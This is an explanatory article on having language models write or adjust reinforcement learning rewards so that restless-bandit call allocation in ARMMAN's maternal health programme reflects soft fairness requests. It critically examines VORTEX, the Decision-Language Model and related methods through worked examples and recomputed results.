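# Writing fairness and other soft constraints into reinforcement learning rewards with a language model

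## Why would anyone want a language model to write part of a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions over time to maximise a numerical reward. Public health programmes and conservation bodies use methods of this kind to allocate scarce resources, such as outreach calls or patrols. The organisation writes its aim as a formula, and an algorithm works out who should get what.

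Since 2024, researchers have tried having a large language model (a system such as Google's Gemini, which learns from text and produces text or code) write some or all of the reward formula from a request in ordinary language. The requests are often about fairness. For example, a manager may want somewhat more calls to go to poorer mothers without losing much of what the programme already achieves. Most of this work comes from one group of collaborators. Milind Tambe of Harvard co-wrote all the main papers and worked on the public health deployment that is their usual test case.

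### ARMMAN's calls

That deployment belongs to ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit whose mMitra programme sends women free automated voice messages about health during pregnancy and their child's first year. The programme has reached 3.6 million women, according to ARMMAN's *mMitra* page. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's poverty line and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the mothers to keep them listening. They can remind a mother what the programme is for, or move the messages to an hour when she has the phone. In 2022, about 20,000 women were enrolling every month, and the health workers had time for 1,000 calls a week.

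The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this case closely. Each week a mother is in one of two *states*: engaging, if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not engaging. For each mother there are two possible *actions*, a call or no call. What she does next week is a matter of chance, and four probabilities describe it: her chance of engaging next week from each of the two states, with a call and without one. The *reward* is 1 for every mother who engages in a given week and 0 for every mother who does not, or R(s) = s if s = 1 stands for engaging. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, so here it turns the current state of all the mothers into a list of whom to call. With s_i(t) for the state of mother i in week t, a_i(t) = 1 if she gets a call that week, and K for the number of calls available, the problem is to find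 the policy that maximises

E[ Σ_t β^t Σ_i R(s_i(t)) ], subject to Σ_i a_i(t) ≤ K in every week t.

The factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later weeks count a little less than earlier ones. A *solver* is an algorithm that takes the reward function, the probabilities and the budget, and returns a policy that maximises this sum, exactly or approximately. R is the *base reward*, the numerical objective the organisation already uses, and a policy's expected total is its *base utility*. The base reward does not depend on a mother's age, income or schooling, so a week of listening counts the same for every mother.

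### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler chooses which arm to pull, and the other arms stay as they are. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) recounts that Gittins and Jones found a simple optimal rule for that older problem, which is to give each arm a score that depends only on that arm and pull the one with the highest score. In 1988 Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unpulled arms don't change. His version fits the mothers, who start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

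This realism makes the problem so hard that nobody can expect to solve it exactly at any useful size. With N mothers there are 2^N combinations of states, and one group in ARMMAN's first trial had 7,668 mothers. A cleverer algorithm is not expected to remove this difficulty in general. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1999) proved that the restless bandit problem is complete for polynomial space, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Computer scientists regard this as stronger evidence of intractability than the more familiar NP-hardness.

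Whittle's way out was to put a price on acting. Suppose that the limit of K calls has to hold only on average, and that the planner receives a small subsidy λ each time she leaves a mother alone. The large problem then falls apart into many small ones, one per mother: is a call to her worth more than the subsidy? The Whittle index of a mother in state s is the subsidy at which the planner no longer cares either way,

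W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call),

where Q_λ(s, a) is the total, subsidies included, that the planner expects after taking action a now and choosing well from then on. (The index makes sense only if a higher subsidy never turns a mother who was best left alone into one worth calling, a property that Whittle named indexability.) Each week the solver looks up everyone's index, and the K mothers with the highest scores get the calls.

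Two invented mothers, neither currently engaging, illustrate what the Whittle index measures. The first has a 5% chance of listening next week without a call and 35% with one, and once she listens, she has a 95% chance of listening again the following week. The second has a 60% chance of listening in any week, whatever she did the week before, and a call raises that to 95% for one week. A call therefore adds more to the second mother's chance of listening next week (0.35 against 0.30), but its effect on her ends after that week. For the first mother, nine tenths of the effect remains with each further week (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9), so one call brings 0.30 / (1 − 0.9) = 3 extra weeks of listening in total. If calls do nothing for mothers who already engage, and later weeks count almost in full, the two mothers' Whittle indices are also 3 and 0.35. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed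 Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of populations that mixed mothers who recover by themselves with mothers who may leave for good, in which a rule that considered only one week ahead did worse than calling people at random.

The index policy is still an approximation. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, studied what happens as the number of arms and the number of pulls grow in proportion. Under some conditions, the index policy approaches the optimum in that limit, but it generally falls short for a finite population. The four probabilities are also estimates. A new mother has no listening history, so Mate and colleagues sorted past participants into 40 clusters with similar behaviour and assigned each newcomer to a cluster using her registration details. When later arguments refer to the policy that "maximises" a reward, a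 real solver produces a policy close to it, based on estimated probabilities.

The system worked well enough in a 2021 trial to be worth keeping. The trial ran for seven weeks with 23,003 mothers. One group received about 225 calls a week chosen by Whittle index, a second received the same number in order of enrolment, and a third received only the calls that mothers asked for. Mate and colleagues counted 1,944 cumulative drops in engagement in the third group. Calls chosen by the index prevented 622 of these drops, and calls in enrolment order prevented 101, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The evidence for a difference between the first two groups is weak (p = 0.098). ARMMAN then used the system, under the name SAHELI, from April 2022 until the project ended in the summer of 2025, and it served more than 350,000 mothers. Some evidence also suggests that listening is a sensible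 thing to maximise. In a later randomised study that Verma and colleagues summarise, mothers who had received calls scored higher than comparable mothers in the control group when interviewers asked whether they were still taking calcium after the birth (0.31 against 0.24).

### What the fixed reward leaves out

A solver that sends calls where they have the most effect will concentrate them. In the first week of the trial, the index list drew on only four clusters of mothers, while the enrolment list drew on twenty. The base reward does not penalise the solver if those four clusters leave out the people an organisation most wants to reach.

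ARMMAN wanted the calls to favour mothers with lower incomes and less education. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, later checked and found that they had. Women without schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called, and households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. But this was luck, because the reward did not include the preference. With other mothers or other estimates, the same solver could have favoured those with higher incomes and more education. The paper left building such priorities into the objective for future work.

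The groups a programme needs to prioritise also change when it enters a new region or the population it serves shifts. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a persistent difficulty at ARMMAN. Managers express such changes in words. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) gives the example of a manager who wants to reach elderly patients more during the flu season. The solver, however, accepts only a number for each person and state.

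An analyst could set the reward by hand, but the reward only indirectly determines who gets a call. A bonus for low-income mothers changes each one's index by an amount that depends on her own four probabilities, and only the resulting ranking decides who is on the list. So the analyst picks a bonus, simulates a few months of calls, looks at who got them, and tries again. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) call this work labour-intensive and point out that it has to be redone whenever the health goals change. A non-profit with a small technical staff may not do it.

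### Soft and formal constraints

Some further wishes don't need a language model because they come with a quantity and a limit. These are *formal constraints*, which a policy either meets or breaks. The weekly budget is one, and the gap between repeat calls is another. SAHELI's designers at first ruled that no mother should get a second call within three weeks of the last. They enforced this by adding dummy "sleeping" states that every mother must pass through after a call before she can be chosen again. Pilot tests then showed that a first call brought back 30% of non-engaging mothers, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%, and Verma and colleagues lengthened the sleeping period to twelve weeks. An engineer could put either limit directly into SAHELI's model.

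By contrast, the request that Xiong and Tambe use as their illustration is a *soft constraint*: "Prioritize elderly patients slightly more than younger patients", even if this marginally reduces short-term utility. It gives a direction and a rough idea of how much utility can be given up, but no threshold that an auditor could use to check whether a given list of calls complies. One could make the request formal by inventing a threshold, such as requiring that at least 30% of calls go to women over 35. But that would be a different request, since the manager never said 30% and might not insist on it if it greatly reduced utility.

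Xiong and Tambe argue for leaving such wishes soft and treating them as a second goal beside the base utility. Strict limits can conflict. If one rule reserves 60% of the calls for one group and another reserves 60% for a group that shares no members with it, no policy satisfies both, and a solver that enforces both finds no solution. Two goals can always be traded off against each other, and the trade-off is open to inspection. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the manager would accept a trade-off, and people reject trade-offs for some demands of fairness.

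### Where the language model comes in

A language model can be used in this process in three ways. It can write an *added reward*, an extra term that the program sums with the base reward before the solver runs, as in VORTEX. A simple added reward might be 0.2 for each week in which a low-income mother engages, so that her listening counts 1.2 and everyone else's still counts 1. The model can instead write the whole reward as code, as in Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model, but then the organisation's old objective survives only as far as the model includes it. Finally, the model can score outcomes by reading a summary of whom a policy served and grading how well that matches the request. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a Social Choice Language Model that uses such grades to help choose among many candidate rewards, although a simulator can supply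 the grades instead.

All of these arrangements leave the solver unchanged, and it still enforces the weekly budget. This is much of their appeal to an organisation that has spent years getting its solver to work.

It is less obvious that words are the best interface. ARMOR, a system that allocated security resources at Los Angeles airport, originally gave its users a graphical panel for adjusting the payoffs, which Verma and colleagues dismiss as rudimentary. A panel shows the user the number she is choosing, but it also requires her to choose one, and a manager who thinks in terms of "slightly more" may not know whether that means 0.05 or 0.5. With a language model she doesn't have to choose, but the solver still needs a number, so the model picks it for her. SAHELI did not settle the question in the field, since Verma and colleagues list steering by language model among the research that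 followed from the project, and Behari and colleagues tested their version in simulation.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a programme can make 100 calls in a single week, at most one to each of 200 people. A hundred of these people belong to group H and would each gain 0.5 from a call. The gain might be the rise in a mother's chance of listening that week. The other hundred belong to group L and would each gain 0.4. Anyone who isn't called gains nothing.

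The solver doesn't need a Whittle index because it is planning for only one week. It ranks people by their gain and gives all 100 calls to H, for a base utility of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The *coverage share* of group L (the fraction of all calls that goes to it) is zero. The manager reads the list and asks for somewhat more calls to L.

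## How does a request become an added reward, step by step?

Xiong and Tambe built VORTEX for requests like this one. A language model proposes a bonus for certain people, an existing solver plans with the bonus included, and a simulator shows who would get the calls. The model then receives a short written comparison with the previous round and proposes another bonus.

### Two goals, one of them undefined

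One goal is the base utility U(π) of a policy π, with later weeks counting in full. The other goal concerns who gets the calls. Let D_π(z) be the coverage share of people with features z, such as low income, and let D_wish be the distribution the manager would like. A good policy keeps the distance between the two small:

C(π) = Div(D_π, D_wish).

Div can be any of a family of measures called f-divergences. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

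In the small case with 100 calls, the solver gives every call to group H, so U = 50. Suppose by "somewhat more" the manager means 30% for group L. The total variation distance is then ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3. Moving 30 calls to L reduces the distance to 0 and lowers U by 30 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 3. Moving 15 calls halves the distance and lowers U by 1.5. Both plans are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no feasible plan does better on one goal without doing worse on the other, and the two formulas alone do not determine which to choose.

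The 30% is only an assumption, though, and Xiong and Tambe acknowledge that C cannot be computed without D_wish. The standard way to pick one Pareto optimal policy is to maximise a weighted sum, λU − (1 − λ)C, but the manager has not supplied λ either. Xiong's slides, *Aligning Task Utility and Human Preferences through LLM-Guided Reward Shaping*, give "slightly prefer" as an example of wording that makes the weight hard to set. To work without D_wish or λ, VORTEX has the language model write a bonus R_h(z) for each feature. The solver then maximises the base reward plus R_h as though an analyst had chosen the numbers. The paper gives one theorem on when such a bonus can replace C, and another on the loop's convergence to a Pareto optimal policy.

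The formula in the paper's main text adds R_h(z_i) to every mother's reward in every round, whether or not she gets a call. This wouldn't affect which policy is best, because a mother's features stay fixed and the total bonus would be the same under every policy. The appendix proof and the prompt instead add the bonus only in rounds when the mother gets a call, so it can affect the choice of policy. Unlike a bonus of 0.2 for each week in which a low-income mother listens, this bonus rewards the call itself, even if the call has no effect on her. If calling a mother earns an extra b, the subsidy for not calling her must also be b larger to make the two choices equally good, so the bonus raises her Whittle index by exactly b.

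### The loop

Each round has four steps.

1. The program assembles a prompt from a fixed part, which describes the task and the output format, and an editable part, which holds the feedback so far. The model replies with a bonus for each feature.
2. The unmodified solver maximises base reward plus bonus within the budget. The program runs the resulting policy in a simulator and records the base utility, leaving out the bonus, and the coverage shares.
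3. The program subtracts the previous round's utility and coverage from the new ones and puts the changes into words. Either a fixed function or another call to a language model can do the wording.
4. The program appends these words to the editable part of the prompt.

The loop stops when the trade-off looks satisfactory or after a set number of rounds. It returns the policy from the last round, even if an earlier policy was better.

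The simulation in step 2 is necessary because a reward determines the calls only indirectly. Kim and colleagues list the repeated simulation and prompting as a drawback, and add that non-profits with sensitive data often cannot send it to a large commercial model. VORTEX largely avoids the privacy problem, at least in the health prompt that Xiong and Tambe print, which contains feature names and a group percentage but no individual mother's record.

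Xiong and Tambe give an example of the feedback for a round in which utility falls from 82.4 to 80.7 and coverage of the target group rises from 22.0% to 27.5%. The feedback includes both changes, then recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for patients over 60, "who are frequently selected but yield no benefit". The changes in total utility and coverage can't support that last remark because they don't show which patients benefited from their calls. If a language model writes the feedback from these numbers alone, it has to guess at the explanation.

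Xiong and Tambe call the appended feedback a "text-gradient", after gradient descent, in which an algorithm changes each parameter by a small calculated step in the direction that improves the objective. The analogy is loose, because appended advice has no step size and the model may ignore it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy on methods that improve a prompt through written feedback, using expert-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. The methods often helped. But deliberately putting wrong answers into the feedback caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks, even though a true gradient computed from wrong answers should point in the wrong direction. The researchers suspect that the feedback mostly improves answer format and general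 habits such as reasoning step by step.

VORTEX might do better, since its feedback contains fresh measurements and the model has only a few numbers to adjust. The convergence theorem depends on this, because it assumes the feedback points in the right direction on average.

### What the prompt supplies

The appendix of the 2025 preprint includes the prompt for the health test. The prompt gives the model the role of a public health planner and describes mothers by income, education and age, each with two possible values. The model has to return six numbers, one for each value. A mother's bonus is the sum of the numbers that apply to her, so a low-income mother with high education gets the low-income number plus the high-education number plus the number for her age.

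The manager's request fills two slots in the model's prompt, a level ("low") and a feature ("income"). The prompt omits the word "slightly". The rest of the prompt adds much of the detail missing from the request. The model must give the favoured group a positive number and the others a negative number or zero, and it must keep the numbers small, "e.g., -0.02 to +0.02". The prompt also includes a goal for coverage, which should rise above the baseline and "towards a 50% target".

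The 50% target is part of D_wish, the distribution that the language model was meant to make unnecessary. Someone chose it by hand, with some reason, since each group makes up half of the simulated mothers and 50% of the calls would match its share. But a manager who asks for a slight preference hasn't asked for proportional coverage, and for some groups the target makes no sense. High-income mothers already get 78% of the calls without any bonus, so the same template would require their share to rise above 78% while moving towards 50%.

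Once the sign, scale and target are set, the model decides little more than the size of the favoured group's bonus and whether to penalise the opposite group. A few lines of ordinary code could do this equally well, so the health test is weak evidence that a language model can interpret a vague request. It does test how the bonus, once added, affects the calls. The generic template in the main text leaves more for the model to decide. It has no numerical target, and it does include the words "slightly higher coverage".

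### The printed log

The appendix also shows the start of one run, with a preference for older mothers. The model assigns +0.02 per call to older mothers, −0.01 to younger mothers, and zero to everyone else. Coverage of older mothers rises from a baseline of 47.6% to 53.3%, and utility falls by about 0.7%, from 8,574 to 8,511.

The program's feedback then reports success because coverage has passed 50%, but the next line recommends a larger bonus for older mothers "to reach 50% coverage". The program seems to add the same sentence whether or not the target has been met. In the second round, the model returns the same six numbers, coverage is 54.0%, and the program repeats its recommendation.

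Fortunately, the model did not follow the advice, which would have pushed coverage further past the target. But because the model repeated itself, the loop refined nothing here. The small differences between the two rounds are noise from the simulation, although the program feeds them back as changes. In the version for AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, published in March 2026, Xiong and Tambe specify that the program collects one simulated trajectory per round. That version keeps the main results but omits the prompt, the log and the worked example of feedback.

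### The simulated mothers

The health test has 800 simulated mothers, with 100 for each of the eight combinations of income, education and age. The planner can make 400 calls a round for 50 weeks. The programme receives a reward of 0.8 a week for each engaging mother and 0.2 for each non-engaging one. The language model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xiong and Tambe tried six preferences, for mothers with high or low income, mothers with high or low education, and older or younger mothers. They ran 50 independent trials of each experiment.

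In the simulation, half of the mothers can get a call each week, a far larger share than in real programmes. Weekly calls reached about 3% of the group in ARMMAN's 2021 trial and 10% (300 of 3,000 mothers) in a later trial that Verma and colleagues describe. The simulated population is also simpler than a real one, because all hundred mothers of a type share the same four probabilities and the solver is given their exact values.

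Without a bonus, low-income mothers get 0.22 of the calls. In his slides, Xiong explains such gaps by saying that the favoured groups are the easiest to engage. The printed probabilities suggest a narrower explanation. Take two mothers with the same education and age but different incomes. In any single week, a call raises the low-income mother's chance of listening at least as much as it raises the other's. She is also somewhat more likely to listen without any calls. But the effect of a call on her fades sooner, so her Whittle index is lower. (In ARMMAN's real programme, the solver happened to lean the other way and favoured lower-income women.)

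With the preference for low-income mothers switched on, their coverage share rises from 0.22 to 0.75. The bonus moved the calls in the direction the manager wanted, which Xiong and Tambe present as a success, but it moved them much further than she requested. Their example request was to "slightly prefer" such mothers, and the target in the prompt was 50%. The high-income group is now almost as under-represented as the low-income group was before.

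### How the bonus turns into calls

The printed probabilities are enough to recompute the Whittle indices and see how large a bonus this takes. Only the gap between the low-income and high-income bonuses matters, because the solver uses all 400 calls regardless. The table gives long-run averages.

| Gap between the bonuses | Low-income share of calls | Base utility per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 433 |
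| 0.04 | 0.36 | 432 |
| 0.06 to 0.08 | about 0.50 | 429 |
| 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.75 | 419 |

The first row agrees with the published baseline, a share of 0.22 and a median utility of about 432. But the calculation puts the baseline share of older mothers at 0.39, compared with 0.476 in the log, so the logged run may have used other settings. Xiong and Tambe cite three possible solvers without saying which they ran.

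The share moves in jumps because all mothers of one type in the same state have the same index, so a bonus that lifts them past another type moves them all up the list together. One of the levels where the share settles is 0.75, with three of the four low-income types getting a call every week. The largest gap in the suggested range, +0.02 for low income and −0.02 for high income, would give a share of only 0.36. The bonuses behind the published 0.75 were therefore probably larger than the prompt suggested, unless the solver was of a different kind. Repeated advice to increase the bonus could have caused this, but the paper does not show the low-income run.

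On these figures, reaching a share of 0.50 lowers base utility by about 1%, and going on to 0.75 lowers it by another 2%. More than two thirds of the loss comes after the target has been reached. In total, about 23 fewer of the 800 mothers listen in a typical week. Xiong's slides describe this loss as "minimal and acceptable", which may well be right, but the programme should decide whether it is acceptable.

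The income share also doesn't show how calls are divided among low-income mothers. Older low-income mothers with little education have the lowest index of all eight types. They get no calls in the baseline, and in this calculation they still get none when the low-income share is 0.75, because the bonus raises the index of all low-income mothers by the same amount and the other three low-income types fill the places first. Mothers with all three marks of disadvantage named in Xiong's slides (low income, low education and older age) therefore gain nothing from a policy that appears to favour them strongly.

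Xiong and Tambe's second test was about wildlife protection. It has 400 patrol areas of four types, based on whether animals are dense or sparse and whether access is easy or difficult. Rangers can patrol 100 areas a week for a year. Each area gives a reward of 0.9 a week when it is secure and 0.1 when it is at risk. Xiong and Tambe again report shifts towards the preferred areas.

The patrol test shows that a bonus of the same size can have different effects in different problems. Based on the printed probabilities, a bonus for areas with dense animal populations must exceed about 0.37 to change the ranking of areas. The gap of 0.04 that raised the low-income share from 0.22 to 0.36 would not change it. Xiong and Tambe print no prompt for this test, so a reader cannot tell what range the model was working with. An organisation that reused the health prompt's range for patrols could wrongly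 conclude that its solver was not applying the request.

### The one rival in the tests

The experiments compare VORTEX with only one competing method, the Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues, in which the language model writes the whole reward. Over five rounds with the low-income preference, VORTEX's utility falls once and then stays high, while its coverage rises steadily. The Decision-Language Model's results swing from round to round, and its coverage peaks in the same round that its utility collapses. The preprint includes similar comparisons for other preferences and for the patrols, but the AAAI version includes only the low-income comparison in its main text.

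This is useful evidence that keeping the base reward in the sum protects it. But the comparison was uneven, because Xiong and Tambe scored the Decision-Language Model on base utility even though, by their own account, it optimises only for the request. A fairer test would have included the old objective in the model's instructions.

An analyst with a simulator would have been a stronger baseline. In the low-income test, the gap between two bonuses is the only number that matters much, so she could run the solver at a dozen values, produce something like the table above, and let the manager choose a row. Xiong and Tambe describe manual tuning as tedious trial and error, which is plausible when a request involves many features, but they don't measure it. Their own loop also needs a solver run in every round, plus a call to the language model, and limits on those calls were the main thing that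 slowed their experiments.

The tests also leave out formal constraints, although VORTEX's first author had already worked on them. Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, require that each arm n be pulled in at least a fraction η_n of rounds in the long run:

lim inf (T → ∞) (1/T) E[ Σ_t a_n(t) ] ≥ η_n for every n.

Their algorithm learns the transition probabilities as it goes. They prove that, with high probability, its total shortfall against each limit grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

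The 50% target can easily be written in this form by setting η_n = 0.5 for each of the 400 low-income mothers, which would reserve 200 of the 400 weekly calls for them on average. Because the limit applies to each mother separately, it would also reach the older mothers with little education whom the income bonus passes over. This would lower total utility somewhat, since calls help those mothers least. Comparing the two methods at the same coverage would require such a run alongside VORTEX's.

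No health workers or programme managers took part in these tests. The researchers chose the six preferences, a simulator produced every outcome, and the paper reports no deployment. The tests therefore don't show whether 0.75 is what a manager would mean by a slight preference. Xiong and Tambe suggest that a manager who dislikes the result could run the loop again with a comment, such as a request for higher coverage. They show two runs that start from the same policy and settle at different points, one with more utility and one with more preference satisfaction.

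## What changes if the model writes the whole reward or scores the outcome?

VORTEX keeps the organisation's old objective as one term in the reward and has the language model adjust a few numbers in the rest. The Decision-Language Model, which VORTEX was tested against, has the language model write the entire reward as code. Instead of writing a reward, a language model can read what happened in a simulation and grade it for fairness, while a learning algorithm works out how to get high grades.

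### Writing the whole reward

The manager types one sentence into the Decision-Language Model, for example "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." A fixed prompt adds a list of yes-or-no features for each mother, such as her age bracket, language, schooling, income and preferred calling time, and an instruction to write one line of Python that computes a reward from these features and the mother's state s (1 if she is engaging, 0 if not).

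Each round has four steps.

1. The language model writes two candidate rewards.
2. For each candidate, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise it within the budget of calls.
3. A program simulates both policies and calculates the share of all engagement that comes from each group of mothers.
4. The language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that better fits the request. The chosen reward goes into the next prompt as an example.

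Behari and colleagues ran two rounds, so each request produced four candidates. They used an early version of Google's Gemini Pro as the language model. They estimated the mothers' behaviour from ARMMAN's 2022 data on 7,668 women, and each run simulated a sample of 48.

They tested 16 requests, with 200 runs of each. For every request they also wrote an intended reward, which they used only for scoring. If R is the total that a policy earns under the intended reward, its normalised score is

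(R − R_random) / (R_intended − R_random).

A score of 0 means the policy does no better than calling mothers at random, and a score of 1 means it matches a policy trained on the intended reward. The old reward, which counts all mothers equally, scored 0.57 on average. The language model's first attempts scored 0.87, and the full loop scored 0.93, though a table in the appendix gives 0.85 and 0.92 for these two. The selection step, which the paper calls reflection, significantly improved scores on 8 of the 16 requests. It sometimes lowered them, as with a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers, where the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92.

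### "Slightly" means 21 times

All 16 requests ask for a slight preference, and all 16 intended rewards use the same two numbers. For the request about the oldest mothers, labelled "Older Bias", the intended reward is

0.1 s + 2 s × [aged 51 to 60],

where the bracket is 1 for women of that age and 0 for everyone else. A week of engagement therefore counts 2.1 for the oldest group and 0.1 for the others, or 21 times as much. Few managers would call that slight. The paper's example of a reward from the full loop is s + 0.2 s × [aged 51 to 60], which values the oldest group 1.2 times as much as the others and is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

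The size of the weight on group L's gains can change which group gets the calls. In the small case with 100 calls, a call is worth 0.5 in group H and 0.4 in group L. If the reward multiplies group L's gains by 1.2, a call to L is worth 0.48 and all the calls still go to H. If it multiplies them by 21, a call to L is worth 8.4 and all the calls go to L.

The full loop's average of 0.99 on "Older Bias" is therefore surprising. Other runs may have used larger weights than the printed example, because the sample prompt in the appendix includes a worked answer to a different request that uses 0.1 and 2 just as the intended rewards do. A language model that copied this answer and replaced only the features would get a near-perfect score whenever it chose the right ones. Several of the printed candidates have this form, so we can't conclude from the scores that the language model knows how large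 a slight preference should be.

### The wrong features and a good score

The scores might still show that the language model picks the right people. The hardest test of this is the request labelled "Technically Challenged", which is to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and slightly prefer the women affected. The intended reward is higher for women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. One of the language model's first attempts gave a higher reward for women who cannot read, women whose husband owns the phone and women who prefer evening calls. Over all runs of the full loop, only about 6% of the features it used were in the intended reward.

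These guesses are plausible, since a woman who cannot read may well have trouble with a phone, and it is unclear from the request which difficulties count. The policies still scored 0.92, which needs explaining.

Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model found substitute features that correlate with the intended ones. Another possibility, based on the printed log, is that the choice of reward made little difference in the simulation. One candidate reward favoured women aged 31 to 50 whose phone belongs to a husband or relative. The other mainly favoured women aged 30 or younger, with smaller bonuses for Gujarati speakers and for women who use a family phone. These rewards have little in common, but their outcomes were almost the same. Women aged 21 to 30 accounted for 84.4% of engagement under the first and 84.8% under the second. Women using a husband's phone accounted for 31.8%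 and 32.5%. If this is typical, a high score is weak evidence that a reward was right.

The feature count can also mark a correct reward as wrong. Another request plainly asks for women who do not own their phone, yet only 11% of the chosen features matched. A reward for everyone outside the category "phone owner: woman" would fully meet that request but count as missing both intended features. The language model probably wrote something like this, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers counted.

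Writing code does have a real advantage over the six separate numbers in VORTEX's health prompt, because it can express combinations, such as a bonus only for mothers who are both Marathi speakers and middle-aged. On requests with several features, when the language model had included all the right ones, it also combined them correctly in 62% to 90% of cases, depending on the request. (An added reward could be code as well, so this is not a reason to discard the old objective.)

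### A proof about finding the weights

Behari and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a language model can find good weights. They assume that it tries values on a grid, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and that it never rates the outcome lower when every weight moves closer to its intended value or stays equally far away. Under these assumptions, adjusting one weight at a time leads to the best point on the grid. They also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could carry out this search.

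The assumption is too strong. Suppose the intended weights for two groups are (1, 1). Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, so (2, 2) is just as good as (1, 1). The weights (1, 2) are closer to (1, 1) than (2, 2) are, so by the assumption they must be at least as good. But (1, 2) gives the second group twice the weight of the first, so the assumption fails whenever the balance between groups matters. Even if a network could do the search, that is no evidence that Gemini did it, and four candidates per request are too few for much of a search.

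### Why base utility is unprotected

In the selection step, the language model is given each group's share of engagement but not the total. Suppose one policy produces 100 weeks of listening, 20 of them by the oldest women, and another produces 50 weeks, 15 of them by the oldest women. The program reports their shares as 20% and 30%. A language model asked to favour the oldest women would naturally pick the second policy, although fewer women listen under it in every age group, including the oldest.

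The prompt offers some protection, because it tells the language model to reward engagement for everyone, and each request begins with "While still prioritizing all". But the language model sets the weight on everyone else's engagement, and a weight close to zero could satisfy both instructions. The test scores wouldn't show the damage, because they count a week of listening outside the favoured group as one twenty-first of a week inside it. The paper doesn't report what happened to total engagement.

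Adding the total to the feedback, as VORTEX does, would let the language model detect a loss but would not force it to respond.

### Training a smaller model to write rewards

The Decision-Language Model trains and simulates four policies for every request. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) moves most of this work to an earlier stage by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to write a suitable reward at once.

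For each of 190 requests, a larger commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote 20 candidate rewards. A Whittle index solver turned each reward into a policy, and a simulator produced the results. GPT-4o-mini then compared 50 pairs of candidates per request, voting ten times on each pair, for 9,500 pairs in all. Direct preference optimisation, the standard training method, adjusts the small model to make the preferred reward in each pair more likely relative to the other.

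Such votes are unreliable when a request is vague, so Kim and colleagues also tried a more cautious version. If a fraction q of the votes prefers the first reward, training replaces q with the least favourable value in the range

q ± √(ρ q (1 − q)),

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ = 0.1, a vote of six to four gives a range from about 0.45 to 0.75. If the small model already leans towards the first reward, training uses 0.45, which pushes it back towards indifference. A vote of nine to one still counts as at least 0.81, so the small model can follow it with confidence.

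The results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini judged the new rewards against those in the training data. With the original votes, the standard method won 55.0% of comparisons and the cautious version 35.3%. With votes corrupted by mixing in the opposite preference at a rate of 30%, the standard method won 45.0% and the cautious version 63.9%. Caution should help when votes are corrupted, but it is odd that corruption nearly doubled the cautious version's win rate. The table has no error bars, so chance may explain much of this. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training votes, so the test measures how well the small model learned GPT-4o-mini's preferences, which may differ from a health worker's.

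The example rewards raise a more basic concern. For the request to prefer young and elderly mothers, the cautious version wrote

s + 3 × [youngest, second youngest or oldest] + 2 × [one of the three lowest education levels].

The education bonus is not in the request. More importantly, neither bonus depends on s or on who gets a call, so both add the same total under every policy, like the bonus in VORTEX's main formula. If the table reproduces the code accurately, the solver would make the same calls as under the old reward. A manager checking this line would see the groups she had named, with large numbers beside them, and might well approve it.

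In the AAAI conference version, Kim and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model performs about as well as the Decision-Language Model and costs much less per request, although checking what a reward does still requires a simulation.

### Scoring the outcome

A manager may recognise a fair result without being able to write a formula for it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model to make this kind of judgement. They gave GPT-3 (the 2022 version text-davinci-002) a description of a task, the user's goal and the outcome of a round, and asked whether the outcome met the goal. They trained a reinforcement learning agent with a reward of 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no".

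One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played the second role for users who would turn down an unfair offer, such as any offer below 30% of the money. GPT-3 had to infer the user's rule from ten examples, or from one example with a short explanation. Its labels were right 91% of the time, and the trained agents made the right choice 90% of the time. Removing the explanation from the single example lowered label accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

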